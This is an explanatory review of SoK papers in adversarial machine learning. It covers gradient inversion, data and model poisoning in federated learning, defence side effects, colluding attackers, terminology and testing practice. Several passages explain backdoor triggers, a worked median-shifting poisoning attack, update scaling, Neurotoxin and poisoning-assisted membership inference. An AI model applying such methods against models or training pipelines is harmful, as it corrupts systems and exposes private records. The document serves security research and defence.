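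The papers differ on how much gradient inversion should worry a hospital. Carletti and colleagues call it one of the most critical threats to federated learning, because it defeats the purpose of keeping data local. Du and colleagues call the threat to practical systems limited. Both statements are defensible, since the first is about the harm a successful attack would do and the second is about how often an attack would succeed against a server's ordinary clients. But a client with few records that takes a single training step is still exposed, and federated learning is supposed to help participants like small clinics.

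Other work leans towards caution about gradient leakage. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks: Data Reconstruction in Realistic FL Settings* at the same symposium as Du's paper. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) promised "fine-grained reconstruction", whereas Du's team had been reassured partly by the loss of fine detail. *No More Guessing* (2026) introduced an attack that can verify its own result, which a server searching for a plausible match cannot ordinarily do. The literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, on several rounds together and on language models. Du's team had doubted the danger to language models, partly because GPT-3's training used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens.

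Oddly, one conference published both SoK papers, and there were other overviews too. At least two surveys of gradient leakage had appeared by 2023. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues wrote a third, *Dealing Doubt* (2024), because they thought the earlier ones had concentrated on servers that follow the protocol. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) was a fourth, and it cites the version of Du's paper that had been public since April 2024. The organisers of 2010 had wanted to reward people for organising a field's research, but they had no procedure for deciding who should do it, and researchers who have spent a year on a taxonomy are unlikely to abandon it because a rival has posted one.

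Das, Zhang and Tramèr independently showed that word counts beat membership attacks, and released their work in the same week as Meeus and colleagues. Because two groups made the same measurement separately, the flaw was unlikely to be an artefact of one group's code. The gradient papers do not support each other in this way, because only one team reran the attacks, and two classifications of the same literature can agree without either being right. The symposium's reviewers could have asked each team to explain where it differed from the other. Instead, the two papers appear about 3,400 pages apart in the same proceedings, and a reader who finds only one will miss part of the argument.

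## Poisoning and how attacks and defences affect one another

Very few SoK papers cover poisoning, although it is a much older subject than gradient leakage, on which USENIX Security published two in 2025. In June 2026 the online bibliography *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* listed no paper with poisoning or backdoors in its title. Its list for 2025 is incomplete, but none of the sixteen SoK papers on AI security that Zhang collected has either term in its title.

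Backdoors are the stealthier kind of poisoning. For example, an attacker adds training photographs of stop signs with a small white square in the corner, all labelled "speed limit". The model then classifies ordinary signs correctly but misclassifies any sign with the square. The closest entry in the bibliography is a 2022 paper on watermarks, because some watermarks are backdoors that a model's owner plants to recognise stolen copies.

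### What filled the gap

Most of the work organising research on poisoning appeared in journal surveys and preprints. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of security against the poisoning of training data by Cinà and colleagues, was published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2023. The same year, Abad and colleagues posted an SoK paper on backdoor triggers in image classification. Other researchers were still citing it as a preprint in 2026.

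*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoors from three attacks that people confuse with them: adversarial examples, adversarial patches that work on any image, and conventional poisoning. A patch fools an untampered model, whereas a backdoor requires tampering with the model and stays dormant until the trigger appears. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classifies attackers by knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Its black-box examples include attackers who distort a shop's recommendations with fake customer behaviour, without seeing the algorithm.

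The benchmark paper *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that the reported success of poisoning attacks on image classifiers often depended on particular, sometimes unrealistic, choices of network and training procedure. Some attacks advertised as "clean-label", meaning that a person checking the poisoned images would see nothing wrong, did not meet that standard. The paper also rejected comparing attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker can modify, which is the usual measure of an attacker's budget and the one the 2018 survey had used to state its theoretical limit on poisoning.

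### Poisoned updates in federated learning

The most substantial SoK paper on poisoning is *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a February 2025 preprint by Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu, Xinlei He and colleagues. It covers only federated learning, where the server cannot check the clients' records because it never sees them.

A malicious client can train honestly on tampered records (data poisoning), send a false update (model poisoning), or do both. Heyi Zhang and colleagues found that attackers mostly use model poisoning to ruin the shared model, and usually use data poisoning or the combination to cause a chosen error, such as a backdoor.

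Suppose 50 hospitals train a model together and an attacker controls ten of them. For each weight, the server uses the median of the 50 proposed changes instead of the average, so a few wild values have no effect. An attack called "A Little Is Enough" calculates how far the attacker can pull the median down without standing out:

1. A majority is 26 of the 50 values. The attacker has ten, so 16 honest hospitals must propose something even lower than the attacker does.
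2. That is 16 of the 40 honest hospitals, or 40%.
3. If the honest values follow a bell curve, 40% of them lie more than about 0.25 standard deviations below the mean.
4. The attacker submits that value ten times, and the median lands on it.

With 24 hospitals, the attacker needs only two honest values beyond its own and can place its false values 1.43 standard deviations from the mean. Either way, the false values look like those of ordinary hospitals.

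Another attack exploits a weakness in many of the server's safeguards, which guarantee only that the combined update lies within some distance of the honest average. If the honest average is 0.1 and the permitted distance is 0.3, the combined update may be −0.2, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The attacker tries to cause this by sending the honest updates back with the opposite sign.

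Backdoor attackers have a different problem, because averaging dilutes their updates. If 100 clients contribute equally, each update counts for a hundredth of the result, so the attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies its update by 100. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the average comes out close to the attacker's model. Because such a large update is easy to notice, the attacker also adds a penalty during training that keeps the backdoored model similar to a normal one. Another method, Neurotoxin, makes the backdoor last longer by updating only the weights that honest clients rarely change.

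Six of the eight model-poisoning attacks in the paper rely on information from other clients. Hospitals in a real federation send their updates to the server, not to each other, so an attacker would first have to intercept other hospitals' updates or control enough hospitals to estimate them. These attacks are useful for testing a defence against a strong opponent, but less useful for judging the danger from a single malicious hospital.

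Heyi Zhang and colleagues mainly criticise researchers for usually testing defences only against the type of poisoning they were designed to stop, either model or data poisoning, when a server cannot know which to expect. Their platform, FLPoison, therefore tests 15 attacks and 17 defences together, under three federated training algorithms and with clients whose data differ to varying degrees.

### When a defence helps a different attack

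Research can also overlook interactions between categories of risk. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) collects cases in which a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to another. It covers seven defences and eight risks, including unfair treatment of minorities, which gives 56 pairs.

They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause most of these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation is how much more likely a model is to label a particular record correctly if that record was in its training data. If a model labels a picture correctly 95% of the time after training on it, and 20% of the time otherwise, the picture has a memorisation score of 0.75.

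Overfitting and memorisation often occur together, but each can occur without the other. Duddu and colleagues trained a tiny network on artificial points in two categories. The network overfitted without memorising when they scattered only the test points across the boundary, and it memorised without overfitting when they pushed only the training points of the two categories close together.

Adversarial training makes evasion harder, but as a side effect it tends to widen the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. An attacker can use that gap to guess which records were in the training set, simply by calling a record a member whenever the model labels it correctly. The true positive rate is then the training accuracy, the false positive rate is the accuracy on new records, and the attacker's advantage is the difference. With invented but plausible figures, an ordinary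 model with 99% accuracy on training data and 92% on new data gives the attacker an advantage of 0.07, while an adversarially trained model with 96% and 80% gives 0.16.

To predict such effects, Duddu and colleagues listed factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, and recorded from the literature how each one goes with the success of every defence and attack. These are the six factors that adversarial training and membership inference have in common:

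| Factor | Adversarial training works better with | Membership inference works better with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training records | more | fewer |
| Rare categories in the data | fewer | more |
| Reliance on features that stay valid in new settings | more | less |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | more | less |
| Difference in behaviour on members and non-members | more | more |
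| Size of the model | larger | larger |

Four rows suggest that adversarial training should reduce membership inference, and two suggest that it should increase it. Experiments by two earlier groups found an increase. Counting the factors on each side would therefore give the wrong answer, so whoever makes the prediction has to judge which factor matters most. Here it is probably the difference in behaviour, because that is what a membership attack measures.

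The table also mixes requirements with effects. Adversarial training needs a large model but doesn't make the model larger, whereas it does change how the model behaves on members of its training set. A developer who keeps the model's size fixed can therefore ignore the row about size but not the row about behaviour.

Side effects also occur in the other direction. Differential privacy protects training records, but according to the same lists it makes evasion easier, because it leaves those records closer to the decision boundary and makes the model's error change less smoothly. Removing outliers, a standard defence against poisoning, increases overfitting because it also discards legitimate but unusual records that the model needed. Overfitting does not appear to increase every privacy risk, since Duddu and colleagues report that it has no visible effect on attribute inference and is accompanied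 by an unexplained decrease in distribution inference.

They give a guideline for turning these comparisons into predictions. They used it to predict the outcome for two previously unstudied pairs and report that experiments confirmed both, which is encouraging, though two cases are few. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such interactions, repeats the finding about adversarial training and notes that nobody has comprehensively evaluated the effect of factors such as model and dataset size.

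### Attackers who help each other

Two years later Duddu and Asokan applied the same reasoning to attackers. In *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), written with Lipeng He and Asim Waheed, they asked when one attack makes another more effective. An attacker looking for an adversarial example may send a model thousands of queries and discard almost all the answers. Another attacker who wants to copy the model could buy those answers or share the cost of the queries.

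In train-test collusion, one attacker poisons the training data and another attacks the finished model. For example, a man might want to know whether the hospital from the privacy games trained its model on his neighbour's record. An accomplice adds several copies of that record, with the wrong diagnosis, to the training data. The model then predicts the false diagnosis confidently if the real record is absent, but less confidently if it is present, because the real record counteracts the copies. The poison therefore makes it easier to tell whether the real record was used.

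The factors for this kind of collusion come from the 2024 paper. Poisoning can add rare cases to the data, widen the difference between members and non-members, or widen the difference between groups such as men and women.

In test-time collusion, both attackers target the trained model, and the first supplies knowledge that the second lacks. The four factors are the quality of the attacker's auxiliary data, how closely its distribution matches that of the training data, and how closely the attacker's imitation matches the original model's behaviour and its architecture.

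Under the guideline for predicting collusion, two attackers can help each other if the first attack raises a factor that benefits the second. If that factor works against the second attack, they probably can't. If the attacks share no factor, the guideline makes no prediction. The second attacker must also lack what the first one offers. For example, an attacker who already has the model's weights doesn't need an accomplice who copies models.

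Duddu, He and colleagues applied the rule to 28 published papers on train-test collusion and 12 on test-time collusion, and it accounted for the papers' findings. This is weak support, because they had drawn the factors from similar earlier work. Predictions about untested cases are a better test.

### The five predictions

Three of the tests begin with gradient inversion. The researchers add the reconstructed records to the auxiliary data that a second attacker uses to train shadow models, which imitate the target.

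| Prediction | What they measured | Without the first attack | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning does not help copying | accuracy of the copy, on pictures in 100 categories | 56.1% | 34.8% |
| Copying helps distribution inference | how often the attacker tells a 45% share of a group from 55%, on celebrity faces | 70% | 98–99% |
| Reconstruction helps membership inference | members found at a 1% false positive rate, on two datasets | 1.5% and 2.5% | at best 3.5% and 2.8% |
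| Reconstruction helps attribute inference | AUC, on two datasets of faces | 0.69 and 0.63 | up to 0.74 and 0.67 |
| Reconstruction helps distribution inference | accuracy, in four settings | 60–63% | up to 71–88% |

All five results point in the predicted direction, but they are not equally convincing.

Shadow models copied from the target let the attacker distinguish even a share of 47.5% from one of 52.5% almost every time, whereas independently trained ones did little better than guessing. The independent models' results had a standard deviation of up to 18 percentage points over five runs, but the improvement from copying was much larger than that.

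The membership result is very small. On the second dataset, the rise from 2.5% to 2.8% amounts to three more pictures out of the 1,000 members tested. On both datasets the benefit peaked when reconstructions made up half of the auxiliary data and shrank when they made up three quarters. Duddu, He and colleagues suggest that errors in the reconstructions add up. This is plausible, but the guideline did not predict this decline.

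In the distribution test, an attacker may not need the second attack. If the training set is either half men or 90% men, and the reconstructed faces are clear enough to identify the men, the attacker can tell which by counting the men among twenty faces, since there would be about ten in the first case and about eighteen in the second. The 2025 retests of gradient inversion also showed that the attack rarely works when clients train as they normally do, so a second attacker could seldom rely on the reconstructed data.

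The poisoning experiment is the hardest to interpret. The text gives poison rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, while the results table gives 5% to 20%, probably because the text put percent signs on fractions. Duddu, He and colleagues say they chose low rates to avoid damaging the target model much, but at the lowest rate in the table, its accuracy on the 100-category image dataset fell from 62% to 34%. The copy's accuracy was 35%, about the same as the target's, so most of the copy's loss of accuracy came from copying a less accurate model. The share of answers on which the copy and the target agreed also fell, from 67% to 40%, which suggests that the poisoned model was harder to imitate. But a backdoor is supposed to leave normal behaviour intact, so this experiment doesn't show how a well-hidden one would affect copying.

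### What a failed prediction would show

The 2018 survey did not explain the empty cells in its table of attacks. The collusion paper has similar gaps in its tables, but it predicts the result for each one. This goes beyond what a survey does, because an experiment could prove the predictions wrong. It still falls short of the strong sense of science discussed at the 2008 workshop, which required quantitative predictions. The guideline predicts only the direction of an effect, so a gain of 0.3 percentage points confirms it as fully as a gain of 28 points.

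The guideline also predicts that collusion is possible for 36 of the 37 pairs of attacks in the tables. The simple rule "more knowledge always helps an attacker" would have matched all 30 predictions about test-time collusion, and four of the five experiments were on pairs of that kind. Predictions that two attacks will not help each other are riskier and would teach more, but the guideline has produced only one, for poisoning and copying.

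One of the 36 doesn't follow from the rule. The paper predicts that attribute inference helps distribution inference because it reveals how the training data is distributed. But its table doesn't link that factor to success at distribution inference, so by the rule the two attacks share no factor and the verdict should have been "unknown". Duddu, He and colleagues write that they found no "unknown" cases.

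If a single prediction failed, the cause would be hard to identify. It might be a badly run attack, a missing factor or a factor that outweighs the others. The paper presents its factors as correlations, not proven causes. But a failure that others could repeat would be valuable, because the predictions rely on some of the same assumptions. For example, if reconstructed records turned out not to improve an attacker's auxiliary data, all five predictions that start from reconstruction would lose their basis. A new result can make a survey that only lists results out of date, but it can't show where the survey's reasoning went wrong.

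No earlier research covered 19 of the 37 pairs, and the five experiments leave 14 of those untested. The code is public, so other groups can test them, which matters because the two SoK papers are not independent. They share two authors, and the second takes half of one of its central tables from the first.

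## Whether the two communities came to share a vocabulary

Papernot and colleagues gave the lack of a "unified lexicon" as one reason for their 2018 survey. Security and machine-learning researchers now share many of their words for attacks, but hardly any of those words came from an SoK paper, and SoK papers still define some of them differently.

### Where the words came from

Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and three colleagues proposed an early vocabulary in *Can machine learning be secure?* (2006) and expanded on it in 2010. They called an attack causative if it influences training and exploratory if it only probes the trained system. A spammer who marks advertisements as "not spam" to mislead a filter in training commits a causative attack. Adding the word "meeting" to a spam message to get it past the filter is exploratory, and so is finding out whether a clinic's letter was in the training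 data.

Papernot and colleagues credit the 2006 paper with the term "exploratory" but never use "causative". They define exploratory attacks as all attacks on a trained model that don't tamper with it. But in their introduction they use the word only for attacks that make the model produce outputs the attacker has chosen, and they call stealing the model an "oracle attack", a term adapted from cryptography. "Exploratory" covers both fooling a model and spying on it, and was probably too broad once each had its own literature.

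"Poisoning" lasted better. Papernot and colleagues credit Barreno's group with this word too, and Nelson and others put it in the title of a 2009 paper on anomaly detectors. The word reached ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2012, when Nelson and Battista Biggio presented a paper there on poisoning support vector machines. That was four years before Papernot and colleagues posted the first version of their survey.

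Sommer and Paxson wrote about "evasion" of intrusion detectors in 2010, and Biggio and others put "evasion attacks" in the title of a 2013 paper. Researchers still credit Biggio's group with the distinction between evasion and poisoning. For example, *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites the group for it and does not mention the 2018 survey in that connection.

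The term "adversarial example" came from machine-learning researchers. According to Papernot and colleagues, Szegedy and others coined it in a paper for ICLR in 2014. "Membership inference" came from security. Shokri and others used it in a paper posted in 2016 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. When Papernot and colleagues described the attack the following year, they used the existing term alongside "membership test" and "membership attack".

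The bibliography of Duddu, He and colleagues' 2026 paper on collusion allows a rough check on which terms machine-learning conference papers use. It lists 21 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Five have "membership inference" in their titles, three have "poisoning" or "poisons", and four have "adversarial". None has "evasion", "causative" or "exploratory". The sample is small, and security researchers chose it, so it probably favours papers that use security terms. The absence of "evasion" is therefore slightly stronger evidence that machine-learning researchers rarely use the word. They know the attack well but usually name it after the altered input.

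The two names for gradient leakage come from two NeurIPS papers in the same bibliography, "Deep leakage from gradients" from 2019 and a 2020 paper whose title begins "Inverting gradients". USENIX Security published two SoK papers on the subject in 2025, and each uses a different name, so a reader who searches the proceedings for "gradient leakage" may well miss the paper on "gradient inversion". Duddu, He and colleagues file both under "data reconstruction", a phrase also used in the title of a third SoK paper from that conference.

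Privacy games are the best example of an SoK paper spreading an idea. Salem and his co-authors turned scattered definitions into a common format that others could build on, though they did not invent the games. They were less successful at settling the names of the attacks. Suri and Evans had moved from "property inference" to "distribution inference" in their own work, but the 2023 paper on games, which they co-wrote, used the older name. In 2026 Duddu, He and colleagues went back to "distribution inference" and cited Suri and Evans for it.

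They also addressed a less obvious ambiguity in the word "inference", which in machine learning usually means running a trained model but in "membership inference" means deducing a secret. In a footnote, they announce that they will write "test-time" instead of "inference-time". Some of their headings now read "Membership Test" and "Distribution Test", apparently because of a search-and-replace, although the text beneath still discusses membership and distribution inference.

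SoK papers can also give an old phrase a second meaning. Sommer and Paxson used "semantic gap" for the distance between an alarm and an explanation of what is wrong on the network. The 2018 survey uses it for the difference between how a malware detector and a PDF viewer interpret the same file. "Closed world" has kept its meaning better, and Apurba and colleagues cite Sommer and Paxson for it sixteen years later.

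### One attacker, several boxes

Nobody in either community needs to have "white-box" and "black-box" explained. But three SoK papers would label the same attackers differently.

| What the attacker has | Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Abdullah and colleagues, 2021 | Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole model | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| the design of the model but not its weights | white-box | grey-box | grey-box |
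| only the model's answers | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| its answers and some of its training data | white-box by definition, black-box in their table | black-box | black-box, with the data recorded separately |

The 2021 and 2026 papers largely agree, which is some progress, but they define the most limited attackers differently. The 2021 paper's "no-box" attacker can query the system but knows nothing about it, whereas the 2026 paper's "no access" attacker cannot send the model anything but can see its outputs for some inputs.

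Two schemes for describing the attacker's data use "no overlap" differently. In the scheme that Suya and colleagues published in 2024, it is the least favourable category for the attacker, and "same distribution" is the most favourable. Duddu, He and colleagues use "no overlap" to mean that the attacker's data and the training data share no records. Suppose an attacker holds a thousand product photographs from the same source as a classifier's training set, but none from the set itself. This data would be "same distribution" in the first scheme and "no overlap" in the second. A reader who combined the two would mistake one of the best-placed attackers for one of the worst.

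Duddu, He and colleagues try to avoid such problems by describing an attacker with seven items instead of a single label:

- role, such as data provider, model trainer or client;
- objective;
- whether the attacker follows the prescribed procedure or deviates from it;
- whether the attacker changes later queries in response to earlier answers;
- knowledge of the model;
- number of queries allowed, which may be none, one, a fixed number or unlimited;
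- knowledge of the data.

They report using the scheme to describe several hundred published attacks from security, machine-learning and computer-vision venues. The scheme is far more precise than the term "black-box", and if researchers filled in all seven items, readers could compare attackers without agreeing on any labels. However, none of its eight roles quite fits someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, whom the 2018 survey would have called an outsider.

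Getting other researchers to use the standard scheme is harder. Papernot's, Abdullah's, Suya's and Du's groups had already published their own, so a researcher who wants to follow the standard now has to choose among at least five schemes.

### The quarrel over "adaptive"

In another footnote, Duddu, He and colleagues write that the machine-learning literature "misuses" the word "adaptive" by applying it to an attacker who knows about the defence. They call an attacker without that knowledge "naïve", because security researchers assume by default that attackers have it. They reserve "adaptive" for an attacker who changes later queries based on earlier answers.

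Suppose an email provider adds a defence that ignores small print when scoring a message. One spammer hears about it, moves "meeting" and "invoice" into the main text, and sends the message once. This attack is adaptive by the usual machine-learning definition but not by the one in the footnote. Another spammer, who has never heard of the defence, sends 500 versions of the message, each time keeping the changes that lowered the spam score. That attack is adaptive only by the footnote's definition. The provider's claim that its filter withstands adaptive attacks could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

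The footnote's references suggest that the split is mostly between cryptographers and people who study attacks on models, wherever they publish, rather than between the two fields, as the footnote presents it. Of the four works cited as misuse, two appeared at machine-learning conferences, including *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses*, which Tramèr and others presented at NeurIPS in 2020. Another appeared at CCS, one of the main security conferences, and the fourth is a 2024 SoK preprint by Fenaux and Kerschbaum on what attackers know. The two works cited for the standard meaning are both about cryptography, one of them a 1998 attack on RSA encryption.

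SoK papers use "adaptive" in both senses. When Papernot and colleagues wrote that adversarial training is weak against "adaptive adversaries", their example was an attack that used a different method from the one in training, which is closer to the machine-learning sense. In their 2025 comparison of guardrails, Wang and colleagues used the term for attacks that adjust their prompts as they go, as the footnote recommends. Zhang writes of defences that must survive "adaptive evaluation", apparently in the machine-learning sense.

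The footnote's point is reasonable, because "adaptive" naturally describes behaviour, not knowledge. The default it relies on is also old. Papernot and colleagues associate it with a treatise on military cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. But security researchers have not always applied it to learning systems. According to Papernot and colleagues, Barreno's group suggested in 2006 that a defender might keep some details of the model secret. Papernot and colleagues rejected this idea as a violation of Kerckhoffs's principles.

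Machine-learning researchers needed the word "adaptive" because many of them had tested defences against attacks that took no account of the defence, and they are unlikely to give it up. To be clear to both groups, a paper can say that the attacker knew the defence, or that the attacker could react to the model's answers.

### A common language from a standards body

The most official attempt to settle the terms came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy and terminology of attacks and defences. It is intended to inform other standards and practice guides by "establishing a common language" for a rapidly developing field.

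NIST's keywords include "evasion" and "data poisoning", the pair that researchers associate with Biggio, but not "causative" or "exploratory". They also include "privacy breach" as a general heading, along with "abuse", "large language model" and "chatbot". These last three reflect systems that the 2018 survey, which focused on classifiers, hardly considered. Keywords cannot show who influenced whom, but NIST did not need an SoK paper to learn about evasion and poisoning, since both words had been in the titles of well-known papers for more than a decade. The field's name was also older than the SoK papers on it. Huang, Joseph, Nelson and others had used "Adversarial machine learning" as the title of a 2011 workshop paper.

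A government glossary has a practical advantage over an SoK paper because its publisher can update it. NIST published the 2025 edition in March, replaced the file on 1 April to update affiliations and improve the figure descriptions, and posted a notice of an error on one page on 3 June. The 2018 survey's loose definition of "white-box", by contrast, will stay unchanged in the proceedings.

An official definition has not stopped researchers from widening the term "data poisoning". Apurba and colleagues call NIST's taxonomy authoritative and credit it with defining data poisoning as the injection of crafted samples into "training or inference data", whereas Papernot and colleagues confined poisoning to training. The wider definition suits the attack that Apurba and colleagues study, in which an intruder adds false records to a database that a language model consults each time it classifies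 network traffic. This attack leaves the model's training untouched, so it would not be poisoning under the older definition. The new usage is sensible, since tampering with stored data feels more like poisoning than like disguising an input. But a survey's count of poisoning attacks will now depend on which definition it uses.

### What SoK authors read

Sharing a vocabulary is easier for people who read each other's papers. Zhang provided some evidence on this in May 2026, while arguing that the field should reward work on defences more. Zhang labelled the works cited in 16 SoK papers on the security and privacy of AI as attacks or defences, based on the title, the SoK paper's description and, if necessary, the abstract. The analysis excludes surveys, benchmarks and works without a clear main contribution. After removing duplicate titles, Zhang had 1,162 works, 644 on attacks and 518 on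 defences.

Of these, 629 came from AI conferences and journals, 279 came from security ones, and the remaining 254 were preprints or came from elsewhere. Security researchers who write SoK papers therefore cite more than twice as much work from AI venues as from their own, which is good evidence that they read the other community's literature, although "AI" here includes computer-vision conferences as well as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

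The figures on attacks and defences are much less stable. Zhang's table of the 16 papers, which counts a work again each time another SoK paper cites it, gives these totals:

| SoK papers included | Attack citations | Defence citations | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| without Suya and colleagues | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| without Li and colleagues | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
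| without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Suya and colleagues surveyed black-box attacks and cited 172 works on attacks, while Li and colleagues surveyed certified robustness and cited 162 on defences. Adding or removing one such paper changes the ratio a lot. Every row still tilts towards attacks, and the median across the 16 papers is about 1.8 attacks cited for every defence. By the table's figures, twelve of the papers cite more attacks than defences, though Zhang gives the number as eleven in the text.

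Zhang also compares the overall SoK ratio of 1.24 with an average of 2.15 for a group of ordinary surveys, but the two numbers are calculated differently. The 1.24 counts each work once, while the 2.15 is the average of each survey's own ratio. Averaging the SoK papers' ratios in the same way gives about 4.3, or 2.3 without Suya and colleagues, so there is no sign that the surveys are more focused on attacks than the SoK papers.

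Similar doubts apply to Zhang's comparison of conferences. The cited works from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR include slightly more defences than attacks, while those from the four main security conferences include two to three and a half times as many attacks as defences. Zhang suggests that the two communities have different publishing norms. This may be true, but Li and colleagues' long bibliography may account for part of the difference, because much of the work on certified robustness appears at machine-learning conferences. The dataset is public, so anyone could easily test this by removing their paper from the comparison.

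The paper also does not report whether a second person labelled the works independently, or how Zhang chose the 16 papers from the larger number available. The selection leaves out the SoK paper by Chen and others on speech recognition, for example, but includes one on privacy methods for linear models that cites no attacks. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how SoK authors present the field and do not measure everything published in it.

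The table's citations add up to 1,350, of which only 188 were duplicates. The 16 groups mostly cite different papers, as one would expect from their different subjects. Of the duplicates, 143 were in the literature on attacks and 45 in the literature on defences, so the groups have more sources in common on how models fail than on how to protect them.

This evidence shows what SoK authors read, but not who reads their papers. Finding that out would require searching the bibliographies of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers for SoK titles, which Zhang did not attempt. Even that count would be an imperfect guide to vocabulary, because researchers rarely cite a source for a word that everybody knows, and a citation in an introduction may be only a courtesy. A better test would take a term that SoK authors defined in an unusual way, such as the model inversion game of Salem and colleagues, and check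 whether machine-learning papers use it with that definition.

### A new rule for preprints

Much of the contact between the two communities takes place on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often long before a conference accepts them. On 31 October 2025, arXiv changed its moderation rules for computer science. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), review or survey articles and position papers must now pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before submission. Authors must provide proof, and The Decoder reported that moderators will probably reject papers without it.

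The administrators were responding to a large number of such articles, many of them AI-generated. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes them as saying that submissions had risen in every category, with a "particularly pronounced" increase in computer science. Anyone can now produce a plausible survey in an afternoon, and volunteers have to sort the useful ones from the rest.

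An SoK paper is partly a review, so the rule could easily apply to it. Researchers who ran substantial experiments, as Du's team did on gradient leakage, could argue that theirs is a research paper, but that would be harder for those who mainly classify the literature. arXiv still accepts some position papers. Zhang's appeared there after the change, so either a conference had accepted it or the moderators made an exception.

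The delay matters for a paper that proposes terminology. Papernot and his co-authors posted their survey 17 months before EuroS&P published it, and Du's team posted theirs 16 months before the USENIX Security symposium. In a subject as new as attacks on language models, researchers could settle on other names in that time. Some SoK papers might not appear on arXiv at all. Duddu, He and colleagues cite Fenaux and Kerschbaum's paper and Abad's paper on backdoor triggers as preprints, two and three years after they appeared. Under a strict reading of the rule, neither could have gone onto arXiv in that form.

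The rule may reduce the number of competing taxonomies by limiting who can circulate one that no reviewer has read. But rival teams will also take longer to discover that they are working on the same subject, and the rule is harder on machine-learning researchers, whose main conferences are not known to take SoK papers.

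## Whether the papers changed how attacks and defences are tested

Researchers can easily agree on a term like "poisoning", but agreeing on a test is harder because their new attack or defence may fail it and go unpublished. Most SoK papers on adversarial machine learning recommend better tests in some form, but it is much easier to list these recommendations than to find out who followed them.

### What the SoK papers asked for

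Some of the rules below are explicit recommendations, and others follow from a paper's criticism of earlier work. For example, Abdullah and colleagues state no rules for testing speech recognisers, but their criticisms imply several.

| SoK paper | What it asks of a test | Evidence that later papers complied |
|---|---|---|
| Sommer and Paxson, 2010 | state the threat model before building a detector | mixed: Abdullah and colleagues still met implicit assumptions in 2021 |
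| Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and access; distrust defences that only hide the gradient | later SoK papers keep the approach but change the categories |
| Abdullah and colleagues, 2021 | report an attack's queries and preparation time; test a defence against someone who knows it | Nafez and colleagues did the second in 2026, but the link is unclear |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | run verifiers on the same networks; compare smoothing methods separately | weak: *CTBench* found unequal comparisons in 2025 |
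| Salem and colleagues, 2023 | write the attack as a game | good: Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues did so in 2024 and cite the paper |
| Suya and colleagues, 2024 | compare attacks that have the same information, by running time and in hard settings | unclear |
| Duddu and colleagues, 2024 | check what a defence does to other risks | *Amulet* (2025) supplies software for this |
| Meeus and colleagues, 2025 | choose members at random; always report a baseline that ignores the model | partial, with shared credit |
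| Du and colleagues, 2025 | attack clients that train as real ones do | unclear |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | measure protection, delay, memory and wrongly blocked requests together | unclear |
| Heyi Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | test every defence against both data and model poisoning | unclear |

"Unclear" means there is no good evidence either way, not that researchers ignored the rule. Counting the later papers that follow each rule would resolve the question for most of these rows. Zhang's dataset can't provide that count because it covers only what SoK authors cite.

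The privacy game has changed practice the most. It also takes the least work to follow, because researchers only have to write a definition more carefully and don't have to run anything new. The rule for verifiers requires a lot of computing and has been followed less, although some of the papers that *CTBench* criticised may be older than the rule.

Abdullah and colleagues set the most demanding standard for defences. In their view, a strong defence works against an attacker who knows exactly how it operates, needs no extra hardware, and doesn't depend on a machine-learning model that the attacker could fool. It should also work at about 20 feet, roughly the diagonal of an average American room (11 by 16 feet), since the attacker may play the sound from the far corner. Of the five defences they examined, one held up against an informed attacker, at a distance of five metres (about 16 feet).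 The inventors of another had tested it only against an uninformed attacker, and those of the remaining three, one of which worked at six centimetres, did not report what the attacker knew.

They also wanted a better measure of whether people notice an attack. Speech researchers had borrowed the ℓ2 distance from image research, but the ear does not respond evenly to changes in sound. According to the paper, a sound has to become eight times as intense to seem twice as loud. A numerically small change can therefore make a recording sound jarring. Listening tests with volunteers did not fully solve the problem, because researchers had not considered the range of ages, first languages, hearing and audio equipment among real listeners.

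For image attacks, Suya and colleagues add a less obvious request to those in the table. They ask researchers whose attacks assume plenty of auxiliary data to also compare them with methods meant for attackers with little, and vice versa, and to show how the results change as the amount of data grows. This would reveal whether an attack outperforms others only because its inventor chose a favourable amount of data.

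### Guidance from outside the format

The best-known rules for testing a defence come from papers other than SoKs, most of them published at machine-learning conferences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, presented at ICML in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR that year. Each supposedly withstood an attacker with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, knowingly or not. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

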